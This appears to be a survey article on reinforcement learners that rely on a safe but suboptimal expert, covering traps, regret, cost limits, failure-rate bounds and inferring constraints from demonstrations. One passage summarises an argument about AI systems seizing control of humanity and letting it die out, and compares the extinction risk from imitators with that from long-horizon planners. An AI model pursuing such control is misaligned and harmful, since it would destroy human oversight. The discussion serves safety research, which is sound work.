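# Learning from an expert who is known to be safe but not known to be optimal

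## Why learning alone is unsafe and imitation alone is limiting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the *learner*) improves at a task by acting and receiving rewards. This trial and error works well in a video game, where losing does no harm, but badly where a single error can wreck a machine or kill a patient. One remedy is to let the learner watch or consult an *expert* (also called an "advisor", "mentor" or "demonstrator"), meaning a person or an existing program with a record of avoiding disaster. But an expert with a good safety record may not do the task in the best way. A cautious surgeon may lose no patients and still operate more slowly than necessary, and a learner that only copies the surgeon will be slow too. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that use the expert's knowledge of danger and still find better actions than the expert's.

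### The learner and the two routes

At each step the learner observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, the environment is a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many theorists *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward tomorrow counts for 99% of the same reward today, and one in a hundred days for about 37%. The closer the factor is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

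Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes every morning. Route A gives a reward of 0.6. Route B crosses an old bridge, and the robot doesn't know whether the bridge will hold. In the safe world it holds, and B gives a reward of 0.9 every day. In the deadly world it collapses at the first crossing and destroys the robot, which receives a reward of 0 that day and every day afterwards.

The usual measure of how well a learner does is its *regret*, the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. For a policy π in an environment μ over m steps, with r<sub>t</sub> the reward at step t, the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as

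$$R_m(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the highest total that any policy could expect, and the second is the total that π can expect. If a learner wastes ten days and then acts perfectly, its regret stops growing, so its regret per day falls towards zero. Theorists call such regret *sublinear* and treat it as a sign that the learner has learned the environment. Linear regret means losing some fixed amount per day forever. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow linearly. The river under the bridge is a trap because a robot lying in it loses 0.6 a day compared with a robot that kept to route A.

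### Heaven or Hell

The robot learns nothing about route B by driving route A. Until it first crosses, its experience is the same in both worlds, so under any rule it is equally likely to make its first crossing on a given day in either world. If it first crosses on day k, its regret after m days is 0.6 × (m − k + 1) in the deadly world and at least 0.3 × (k − 1) in the safe world, for the days it spent on A. With a weight of one third on the deadly world and two thirds on the safe world, the average regret is at least 0.2m for every k. It is also 0.2m if the robot never crosses. Every possible robot therefore has a regret of at least 0.2m in at least one of the worlds. A robot that crosses on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise never crosses, has a regret of exactly 0.2m in both, so no rule can guarantee a lower regret across the two worlds.

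An early version of this argument appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The system's first output sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. A second environment swaps the two outputs, so no single system does well in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The robot is better off than that system because it knows that one of its two actions is harmless, so it can stay out of the river. But it needs more than this to achieve sublinear regret, because a robot that always takes the safe action still loses 0.3 a day if the bridge is sound.

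A learned model of the environment doesn't help if it leaves out rare outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a lower bound on the losses of planners that use only a model's average prediction of what an action will do. The proof uses two environments with identical average predictions. In both, a crossing leads to the goal in T units of time, but in one it has probability p of ending in a state with no way out. The planner gets the same inputs in both environments, so it makes the same choice. Over an episode of length L, its losses in the two environments add up to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. With L = 200, T = 40 and p = 0.1, that is 8 units.

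Another approach is to start with a probability for each world and maximise expected reward. Crossing on the first day is worth 0.9 times the probability of the safe world, while staying on A is worth a certain 0.6. So the robot should cross if it puts the chance of the deadly world below one third, and otherwise keep to A for good. This is sensible given the initial belief, but nothing the robot sees on A will ever correct a bad belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows a severe form of this problem in AIXI, an idealised learner that gives some probability to every computable environment. For any computable policy, some starting belief makes AIXI stick to that policy, as long as the expected rewards don't fall too close to zero.

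### Assuming the danger away

Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning rest on assumptions that rule out the deadly world. In episodic learning, the environment returns to its starting state after every episode, so a learner that wrecks its robot loses at most the rest of that episode. Other work assumes that the learner can always get from any state to any other. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify traps as the difficulty in learning by acting and look for weaker conditions that still allow learning. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward remains attainable after any finite sequence of actions. In a recoverable environment, a learner can come close to the best average again and again, but may not stay there. To ensure that it can, they also require fast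 recovery: after k bad steps, an agent that now knew the environment could catch up with one that had acted well all along, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. For any countable class of environments that meet both conditions, a single policy achieves the best average in all of them. The deadly world fails even the weaker condition, recoverability, because one crossing lowers the best attainable average from 0.6 to 0.

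Another option is to leave the environment alone and change the scoring. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes counting the wrong first step towards hell as one wrong decision, instead of as the loss of all future reward. It calls this "fairer", because the system had too little information to choose correctly. This seems right to me as a judgement about blame, but it is of little use to the robot's owner. Plaut and colleagues point out that under this scoring a learner in hell counts as a success, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

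[Correction: the third sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "As a judgement about blame this is reasonable, but it is of little use to the robot's owner."]

These assumptions suit games and simulators but not a self-driving car, which, as Plaut and colleagues put it, cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. Kosoy adds spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, at least where a simulation can't capture enough of the physical world to train in. Methods built on these assumptions also tend to lead the learner into any traps that exist. The convergence proof for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) notes this requirement and that a learner exploring every part of an environment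 will eventually enter a trapping state, which ends the exploration.

Hard-coded protections are often enough to keep a system safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can list the possible disasters in advance, which they probably can't for a system running a power grid.

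### Learners that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than sublinear regret, but it is still dangerous. A learner is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current situation, so past disasters don't count against it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for such a learner, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the learner's value never approaches the maximum. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that its destruction has become inaccessible.

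The proof relies on the robot's need to try everything. Suppose that crossing a different bridge gives a reward of only 0.1 and destroys the robot one time in a hundred. Even after fifty poor crossings, there is a computable world that matches everything the robot has seen so far and in which the fifty-first crossing brings maximal reward forever. A robot that never crossed again would be far from optimal in that world, so an asymptotically optimal robot has to go back. The same reasoning applies after every later crossing. The chance of surviving 500 crossings is below 1%, and the chance of surviving an endless series of them is zero.

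An agent counts as "incapacitated" when recognisable opportunities to cause the destruction with at least some fixed probability stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, but that is an interpretation and not part of the proof. A warehouse robot with no way to cause the destruction might meet the definition and still work perfectly well.

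The theorem also assumes that the learner must succeed in every computable environment. It doesn't apply to a learner that can rule some of them out, or whose designers accept that it may miss a hidden heaven. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would end in flight, and never testing it. Giving up asymptotic optimality seems right in that case, and the child could do so safely because of what people already know about falling. Kosoy points out that avoiding traps generally requires prior knowledge. For any task that people can do, somebody already has that knowledge. Much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, but an expert can supply it by acting.

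### Copying the expert

The simplest way to use an expert is to imitate it. The learner studies *demonstrations*, which are recorded runs of the expert's behaviour, and learns to choose the actions the expert would choose. If the expert always takes route A, the robot does too, without needing to know what is wrong with B.

An agent that imitates a cautious expert well will also be cautious. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a version of this for environments that never reset. If an event would be unlikely with the expert acting throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. The imitator acts only to the extent that its plausible models of the expert agree, and otherwise lets the expert choose. The paper tests this on a simulated travel agency whose clients quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes.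 In 20 runs no client quit, and the expert had to choose on about 487 of 32,768 steps.

Less careful copying can go wrong because a small mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where further mistakes are more likely. The same paper reviews a result by Ross and Bagnell in which an error rate of ε on the states the expert visits bounds the imitator's errors over T steps by T²ε. Most of the formal work on imitation also assumes that the learner can restart, which for a driving program would mean getting a new car after every crash.

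A learner that copies an expert perfectly also copies the expert's mistakes, as well as its caution. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, call this a performance "ceiling", because without a reward or some other correcting signal the learner cannot improve on what it copies. They add that experts are rarely optimal in practice. In driving, for instance, nobody can say exactly what optimal behaviour would be, and ordinary demonstrations are much easier to collect than verified optimal ones. A robot that copies a route-A expert earns 0.6 a day. Its regret is zero relative to the expert, but 0.3 a day relative to the best policy in the safe world. A guarantee of low regret therefore means little until one knows the benchmark. Plaut and colleagues, for example, measure regret against the mentor.

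Imitation learners can sometimes outperform their demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) learn from several demonstrators who are good at different parts of a task, and the combined policy can outperform the best of them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) studies how ranking demonstrations from worse to better can let a learner extrapolate past the best one. Both approaches need information beyond a single expert's behaviour, and neither would help the robot if every demonstration showed route A.

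Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add rewards so that the learner can outperform the expert. Their learner follows the expert's guidance while it is useful and relies on its own experience once it can do better. It achieved up to 130% higher returns than a standard reinforcement learner without an expert. But it gains its experience by exploring, and it switches between guidance and experience based on performance, not danger. This brings back the original risk for the robot, which can only learn that B yields 0.9 by driving onto the bridge.

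Amodei and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the learner takes a baseline policy from demonstrations and explores only a limited distance from it. How far it can safely go depends on what the expert's behaviour reveals about the actions the expert doesn't take. An expert who always drives route A may know that the bridge on route B is rotten, or may never have looked at it. The problem is to use the expert's behaviour to keep the learner safe without limiting the learner to the expert's performance.

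## What it means to know that an expert is safe

Researchers who build learners around a safe expert don't all mean the same thing by "safe". The differences matter because a learner can copy an expert faithfully and still come to harm, if the expert was safe in a sense that doesn't carry over to the learner. The literature contains four main claims:

1. *Trap avoidance*: no action that the expert might take, in any state, leads into a trap.
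2. *A cost limit*: the expert's policy as a whole keeps expected cost below a threshold.
3. *A clean record*: the expert has never caused a given event, such as a death.
4. *Relative safety*: the expert is less dangerous than the alternatives.

### Traps, costs, records and comparisons

Kosoy gives an exact version of trap avoidance. Let V⁰(s) be the highest long-run reward still attainable from state s, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1 and temporary losses stop mattering. The trap-avoiding actions in s are

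$$\mathcal{A}^0(s)\;=\;\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^0(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big],$$

where s′ is the state that follows. An action avoids traps, in other words, if it leaves the best attainable future as good, on average, as any other action would. Route A qualifies even in the safe world, where it earns 0.3 a day less than route B, because the robot can switch to B tomorrow. Route B in the deadly world doesn't qualify, because crossing cuts the best attainable reward from 0.6 a day to 0. Since the definition compares actions with one another, at least one action always qualifies. Suppose a surgeon can choose between two operations with survival rates of 98% and 97%, and survivors do equally well after both. The first operation avoids traps by this definition and the second doesn't, but a surgeon who always picks the first still loses one patient in fifty.

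The cost limit comes from the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use it to model drivers who have different destinations but share the same rules of the road. Each action a in state s has a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a policy π is safe if its expected total discounted cost stays within a threshold ξ:

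$$J(\pi)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\le\;\xi .$$

If there are several costs, the policy has to satisfy one such inequality for each. The learner tries to find the safe policy with the highest reward.

Because J is an average, this kind of safety permits rare disasters. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, everything else costs 0, and the threshold is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, an expert who crashes in 0.5% of runs has an expected cost of 0.005 and counts as safe, although a million runs would include about 5,000 crashes. Discounting loosens the limit further for late crashes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for only about 0.37, so an expert could crash at that point in 2.7% of runs and stay under the threshold. The average also doesn't distinguish one crash in 200 runs from a scrape costing 0.01 in every second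 run, since both come to 0.005. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that maximising the expected return doesn't necessarily prevent rare, large losses. If a designer set the threshold to zero, any chance of a crash would make a policy unsafe, and probably no policy would pass on a real road.

An expert's clean record describes only the past. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rely on such a record to design an agent that probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the idea to humanity. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few who did would accept human extinction, so an AI system that took control and then let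 humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody has ever been able to take total control. If that explains the clean record, the record is no evidence about what an imitator would do with more power than any human has had. The objection seems right about the record, but it doesn't refute the premise that very few people with total control would accept extinction, because that premise rests on what people want rather than on what they have done.

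Cohen and Hutter end the 2025 paper with a claim of relative safety. They regard the extinction risk from imitators as small, unlike the risk from systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be competent rather than humanlike. Such a comparison can be a good reason to choose one system over another, but it doesn't limit how much harm the safer one may do. For self-driving cars, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) considers a target of half the human failure rate. A fleet that met this target would still have about seven failures per billion miles.

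### From safe policies to safe actions

A safe policy can include actions that would be unsafe if different actions followed them. García and Fernández start from a definition by Geibel and colleagues, in which the risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability that following π from s ends in an error state, such as a crash. The same state can therefore be low-risk under one policy and high-risk under another. A rally driver who knows when to brake and how to correct a slide can safely enter a bend at 120 km/h, but a learner that copies the entry speed and then brakes too late goes off the road. Kosoy's definition also depends on later actions, since V⁰ assumes the best possible actions from the next state onwards. Under this definition, entering the bend avoids traps as long as some policy could get the car round it, whether or not the learner has that policy.

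Combining the actions of two safe experts can also cause a crash. Suppose a car is two steps from a wide barrier in the middle of the road. It can move one lane sideways per step, and it must be two lanes to the left or right when it reaches the barrier. One driver always steers left twice and another always steers right twice, so neither crashes. A learner that copies the first driver on the first step and the second driver on the second step returns to the middle and hits the barrier.

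Both drivers satisfy any cost limit, and both have clean records. What the right-hand driver lacks is trap avoidance, which covers every state, including those the driver would never reach alone. With the car one lane to the left and one step to go, steering right leads into the barrier. If both drivers avoided traps in every state, the learner could alternate between them as it liked. Each action would preserve the best attainable long-run reward on average, so any sequence of such actions would preserve it as well. (The learner might still never collect that reward, because it could put off the useful work forever.)

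Under a cost limit, a learner can safely mix whole policies but not single actions. If it tosses a coin before each trip and follows one of two safe drivers to the end, its expected cost is the average of the two drivers' costs, so it stays within the threshold. Lindner and colleagues use this fact to build sets of safe policies. They also note that in some constrained problems every optimal policy is random. Suppose route A earns 0.6 a trip at no risk, route B earns 0.9 on average but has a 2% chance of a crash that costs 1, and the threshold is 0.01 per trip. Always taking B would break the limit and always taking A would earn only 0.6, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 0.75. Someone watching this policy couldn't sort the routes into safe and unsafe ones, because the safety of route B depends on how often the driver takes it.

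*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) addresses the dependence on later skill by adding a safety layer to a learner that imitates human drivers. The layer allows an action only if a fallback manoeuvre that stays safe in the worst case is available afterwards. Safety then depends on whether this car could recover with a manoeuvre it already has, not on whether an ideal driver could. The imitation error grows linearly with the length of the run if the learner trains with the layer, but can grow quadratically if the layer is added only after training.

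In García and Fernández's method, the expert takes over when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state. The expert must therefore be able to act safely in risky states, so a clean record on its own trips is not enough. The right-hand driver, for example, would be no help to a car that had already moved left.

### How much a clean record proves

Designers rarely know an expert's failure rate. What they usually have is a number of past decisions with no failures among them. Suppose each decision fails independently with probability p, so that the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

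$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the failure rate were any higher, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it instead of concluding that the drug is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

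After 10,000 clean decisions the bound is 0.0003, so a learner that copied the expert perfectly could still fail up to about 300 times in a million decisions. That is the top of the plausible range. Someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would now expect about 100 failures, and the true number could be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by numbers of uses for language models, and notes that the method assumes independent uses and fixed conditions.

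A clean record proves less as the disaster in question gets rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test without failures should shift the odds between a higher failure rate p₁ and a lower one p₀. The odds on the higher rate change by a factor of

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

By this formula, 10,000 decisions without a failure lower the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by a factor of about 150. They lower the odds that it is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000 by only about 5%. As failures get rarer, the amount of evidence needed soon becomes impractical. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* calculates that a self-driving car would have to drive about 844 million miles without a failure, including a safety factor of 2, to show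 with 95% confidence that it fails half as often as a human driver.

Near misses can add information that a count of failures leaves out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a language model was to respond harmfully to each request. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. An observer might similarly forecast a driver's crashes by recording how close each trip came to one.

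The rule of three also depends heavily on the decisions being independent. Suppose a driver made the 10,000 decisions over 100 days, none of them icy, and would crash on any icy day. The record then contains only 100 independent observations of the weather, so the upper bound on the proportion of icy days is 3%, or about eleven days a year. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give similar reasons to expect clustered failures, such as a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a series of mistakes. They calculate the least confidence that an assessor could justifiably have in a system after a test, allowing for doubts about independence. In some of their scenarios, a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. This can happen because a long unbroken run of successes is also what one would expect if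 successes came in streaks, while scattered failures are evidence against streaks. They also find that if the assessor has too little confidence in the system beforehand, more good results eventually lower that confidence.

### When the learner's situation is different

An expert's failure rate, however small, holds only under certain conditions. Cohen and Hutter (2020) suggest that in a simple environment, a learner could take only actions it has already seen the expert take in the current state. In a complex environment, the same state hardly ever comes up twice, so the learner would rarely have seen the expert act in it. If the environment changes, an action that was safe for the expert last year may not be safe now.

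The learner can also change the conditions through its own behaviour. A copying mistake may take it into situations the expert never met, and a learner that tries to improve on the expert deliberately seeks them out. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives a severe example. It studies planners that choose actions using a model of their environment, including one whose model leaves out a rare rule. The share of random runs that met the rule fell about a hundredfold across the experiment's settings, but the planner with the incomplete model met it in every episode at every setting. Planners search for whatever their model rates highly, which can lead them directly to situations where the model is wrong. A planner with the correct model never met the rule in 20 episodes, but the paper describes this as "no occurrence in the sample, not a demonstrated impossibility". By the calculation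 above, 20 episodes without an occurrence are compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

An expert may also have information that the learner doesn't. Suppose a driver checks a forecast of the river's height every morning and crosses the old bridge only when the water is low, which is on half of all days. In the recordings, the driver crosses half the time and never has an accident. A learner without the forecast that crosses equally often, but on random days, will be on the bridge at high water one day in four, even though it takes only actions that the expert also takes. Kosoy's analysis excludes this case by assuming that the advisor's choice depends only on a state that the learner can also see.

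Sometimes the expert doesn't have the relevant knowledge explicitly. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the sequence is so complicated that nobody would expect the mentor to stumble into it. Such a mentor is safe to imitate but might not be much use as a supervisor.

### An expert who exceeds the limit

So far the expert has been safe in at least one sense, but *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) studies what happens if the expert's own policy is too dangerous. In apprenticeship learning, the learner doesn't know the reward. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, works out weights that would explain the expert's behaviour, and looks for a policy that does well under those weights.

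Zhou and Li's first example is an 8 × 8 grid in which the learner has to get from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells are unsafe, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert follows the optimal policy for the true reward, which enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps in 24.6% of runs. Yet none of the 10,000 demonstrations enters one. A random sample would have included about 2,460 unsafe runs, so the demonstrations can't have been chosen at random. Zhou and Li observe that human experts tend to demonstrate only their successes. Applying the rule of three to these demonstrations would put the expert's failure rate below 0.03%, about 800 times too low.

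The apprentice does much worse than the expert, and its learned policy enters an unsafe cell in 82.6% of runs. Its inferred reward identifies the goal but gives the unsafe cells similar values to their neighbours, because no demonstration showed anything going wrong there. The expert isn't safe either if the designers set the limit at 20%.

Zhou and Li add a program called a model checker, which calculates the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. If that probability exceeds a set limit, a second program produces a counterexample, which is a set of possible runs that end in unsafe states and whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for new reward weights that keep it close to the expert and far from the counterexamples. After each failed check it gives more weight to safety, and after each success it goes back to matching the expert as closely as it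 can. On the grid, a limit of 20% produced a policy that entered unsafe cells in 19.0% of runs. A limit of 5% reduced this to 4.2%, far below the expert's own rate.

The algorithm is guaranteed to return a policy that meets the safety limit and is at least as close to the expert's behaviour as the safe policy it began with. But somebody has to supply that first safe policy, a list of unsafe states, and a model of the environment for the checker. The improvement on the expert's safety comes from these inputs, not from the demonstrations. In the second experiment, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps and must not let the pole tilt too far while the cart is away from the centre. Zhou and Li built the model for this experiment from sampled data, so the calculated probabilities are only as accurate as that model.

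| Cart-pole policy | Probability of a violation | Average steps with the pole up |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall rather than move the cart away from the centre. In the third experiment, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without speeding near the edges. The safest policy there stays at the bottom, and with a limit of 20% the learner never reached the top in the 66 steps allowed.

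### Safety and optimality as separate claims

Safety and optimality do not guarantee each other. The safest cart-pole policy is nearly useless, while the expert on the grid is optimal for its reward but too dangerous for a 20% limit. Kosoy therefore requires separately that an advisor never enter a trap and that it have some chance of taking an optimal action. If all actions are harmless, as in a choice between slot machines with different average payouts, an advisor who picks at random meets the safety condition but still has high regret.

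An action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 must also avoid traps in Kosoy's sense, because no temporary gain could make up for the long-run reward lost by entering a trap. This protects against a harm only if that harm lowers the reward. A delivery robot rewarded only for delivering parcels can be optimal but unsafe for pedestrians. A learner with a low discount factor may also accept a later trap in return for reward now.

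Evidence that an expert is safe is only weak evidence that it is optimal, and vice versa. A driver who takes the best route and one who takes a slower but equally safe route are about equally likely to complete 10,000 trips without a crash, so a crash-free record barely helps to tell them apart. Good performance is weak evidence of safety because rare disasters have little effect on a short record. Suppose a driver saves ten minutes a trip by cutting safety margins, and crashes on average once in 10,000 trips. That driver has a 90% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without a crash, and the record would then show only that they are faster than a cautious driver.

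García and Fernández assume that their baseline policy is safe and suboptimal, since otherwise learning would be pointless. To measure how far an expert is from optimal, an observer would need to know what the other available actions would have earned, but an expert's record contains no results for actions the expert never takes.

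## What the actions an expert avoids reveal

Even without results for route B, the robot can treat the expert's avoidance of it as evidence. If B is the faster route, the expert presumably has some reason for not taking it, and danger is an obvious candidate. The argument has four premises:

1. Leaving danger aside, B brings more reward than A.
2. The expert knew this, and also knew whether B was dangerous.
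3. The expert wanted the reward.
4. The expert never took B.

If all four are true, then B is probably dangerous, or at least breaks some rule that the expert follows.

A learner can see from the demonstrations that the expert never took B. To infer that B is unsafe, it also has to know in advance that B would bring more reward, because an expert avoids a slow route whether or not it is dangerous. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. Like most researchers working on this problem, they therefore assume that the learner knows the reward. Lindner and colleagues don't make this assumption, because their learner only mixes policies that the demonstrations show to be safe.

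A suboptimal expert may lack the knowledge or the motive that the argument requires. A driver who has never looked at a map doesn't know that B is faster, and a driver paid by the hour may not care. Another driver may know that B is faster but not know whether the bridge is sound, and avoid it as a precaution. All three would avoid a sound bridge, so their avoidance is no evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

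### How much the robot should infer

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that route B is deadly. The expert is safe, so in the deadly world the expert never uses B. Let h be the probability that the expert would never use B even if it were safe, whether from ignorance, habit or excessive caution. After a long record that shows only route A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{deadly}\mid\text{expert never uses B})\;=\;\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,h}.$$

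| h | Probability that B is deadly | Expected daily reward on B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.62 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.74 | B |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | B |

For a robot that maximises expected reward, the threshold for crossing is still one third, and the probability of collapse falls below it once h exceeds about 0.22. At h = 0.01 the robot stays on route A, but at h = 0.5 it crosses the bridge despite estimating an 18% chance of collapse. A designer who sets h high to avoid overstating the expert's competence therefore gets a robot that takes more risk.

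The arithmetic is correct. An incompetent expert's avoidance is weak evidence, and the robot's prior was that the bridge was probably safe. But the robot's choice depends on a number that the designer may have to guess, and a wrong guess can destroy the robot.

Whether a longer record helps depends on why the expert might be suboptimal. Suppose the expert knows that B is better if it is safe, but absent-mindedly takes A on 30% of mornings, independently each day. If B were safe, the chance of seeing A ten times in a row would be about 6 in a million, so ten days of A would make the robot almost certain that B is deadly. But a driver who has never looked at a map will take A on all of the next 10,000 mornings, so watching them for longer doesn't reduce h. A learner that treats fixed habits as random slips will be far too sure that the expert is avoiding danger.

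The robot could estimate h from the expert's choices elsewhere. If the expert took the faster road at 99 of 100 other junctions where the robot knew both roads to be safe, then an h of about 0.01 would be reasonable, provided the bridge resembles those junctions. The robot could also use other evidence, such as the expert stopping to inspect the bridge before turning back. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) likewise takes a Bayesian approach to inferring constraints, but its learner also gets a ranking of groups of demonstrations.

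### If it were safe, the expert would have done it

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the argument from avoided actions into an algorithm for robots. The algorithm is given how the robot moves, where each trip starts and ends, and how much distance or energy each trip takes, but not which areas are off limits. In the basic version, the expert's trip takes the least distance or energy of any that stays out of those areas. Any trip that meets the known conditions and takes less must then enter a forbidden area, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

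The algorithm finds lower-cost runs by *hit-and-run sampling*. Starting from the demonstration, it repeatedly changes the run by a random amount in a random direction, while keeping the cost below the demonstration's. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a map of safe and unsafe cells in which every cell the expert passed through is safe and every lower-cost run passes through at least one unsafe cell. Many maps may meet these conditions, so the algorithm counts a cell as definitely unsafe only if it is unsafe in all of them.

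A long run that scores better than the demonstration provides little information. If it passes through ten unknown cells, it rules out only the maps in which all ten are safe, or 1 in 1,024. If a better-scoring run differs from the demonstration in a single unknown cell, that cell must be unsafe, which rules out half of all maps. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstration fixed and vary short pieces of it.

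Even a perfect expert reveals only the edges of forbidden areas. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can be certain that a point is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of an edge. The robot would have to pass through this outer shell to get any deeper, so the shell alone is enough to explain why the expert stayed out. If the expert is trying to minimize path length and drives in a straight line, the demonstration reveals nothing about forbidden areas, even if the ground on either side is dangerous, because there is no shorter path to learn from.

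Chou and colleagues also consider an expert whose run has a cost up to 1 + δ times that of the best safe run. The learner can then be sure that a run is unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. Suppose the expert takes route A, which takes 30 minutes, when route B would take 20. If the expert's route is at most 20% slower than the best safe route, every route under 25 minutes must be unsafe, including B. If it may be up to 50% slower, the cut-off falls to 20 minutes and the learner can no longer tell whether B is safe.

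As Chou and colleagues note, the learner may learn very little from this cautious rule if δ is large. They propose instead assigning a probability of being unsafe to each run whose cost falls between the two costs, but this brings back the problem of choosing h. It is also hard to see how a designer would know δ, because δ compares the expert with the best safe route, which the learner is trying to find.

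*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. When the method forbids something the expert could have done but didn't, fewer alternatives remain, so the demonstrations become more probable. The method tends to forbid too much because the only firm limit is that no constraint may conflict with a demonstration. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) tests a related algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time. The fifth was correct, but the sixth forbade a harmless spot just outside the area the demonstrations covered.

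### A game between policies and constraints

Listing the runs that earn a higher reward than the expert's becomes impractical for a robot with many joints and long tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with a game between two algorithms. The *policy player* looks for policies with a high reward, and the *constraint player* looks for constraints that would explain why the expert didn't follow those policies.

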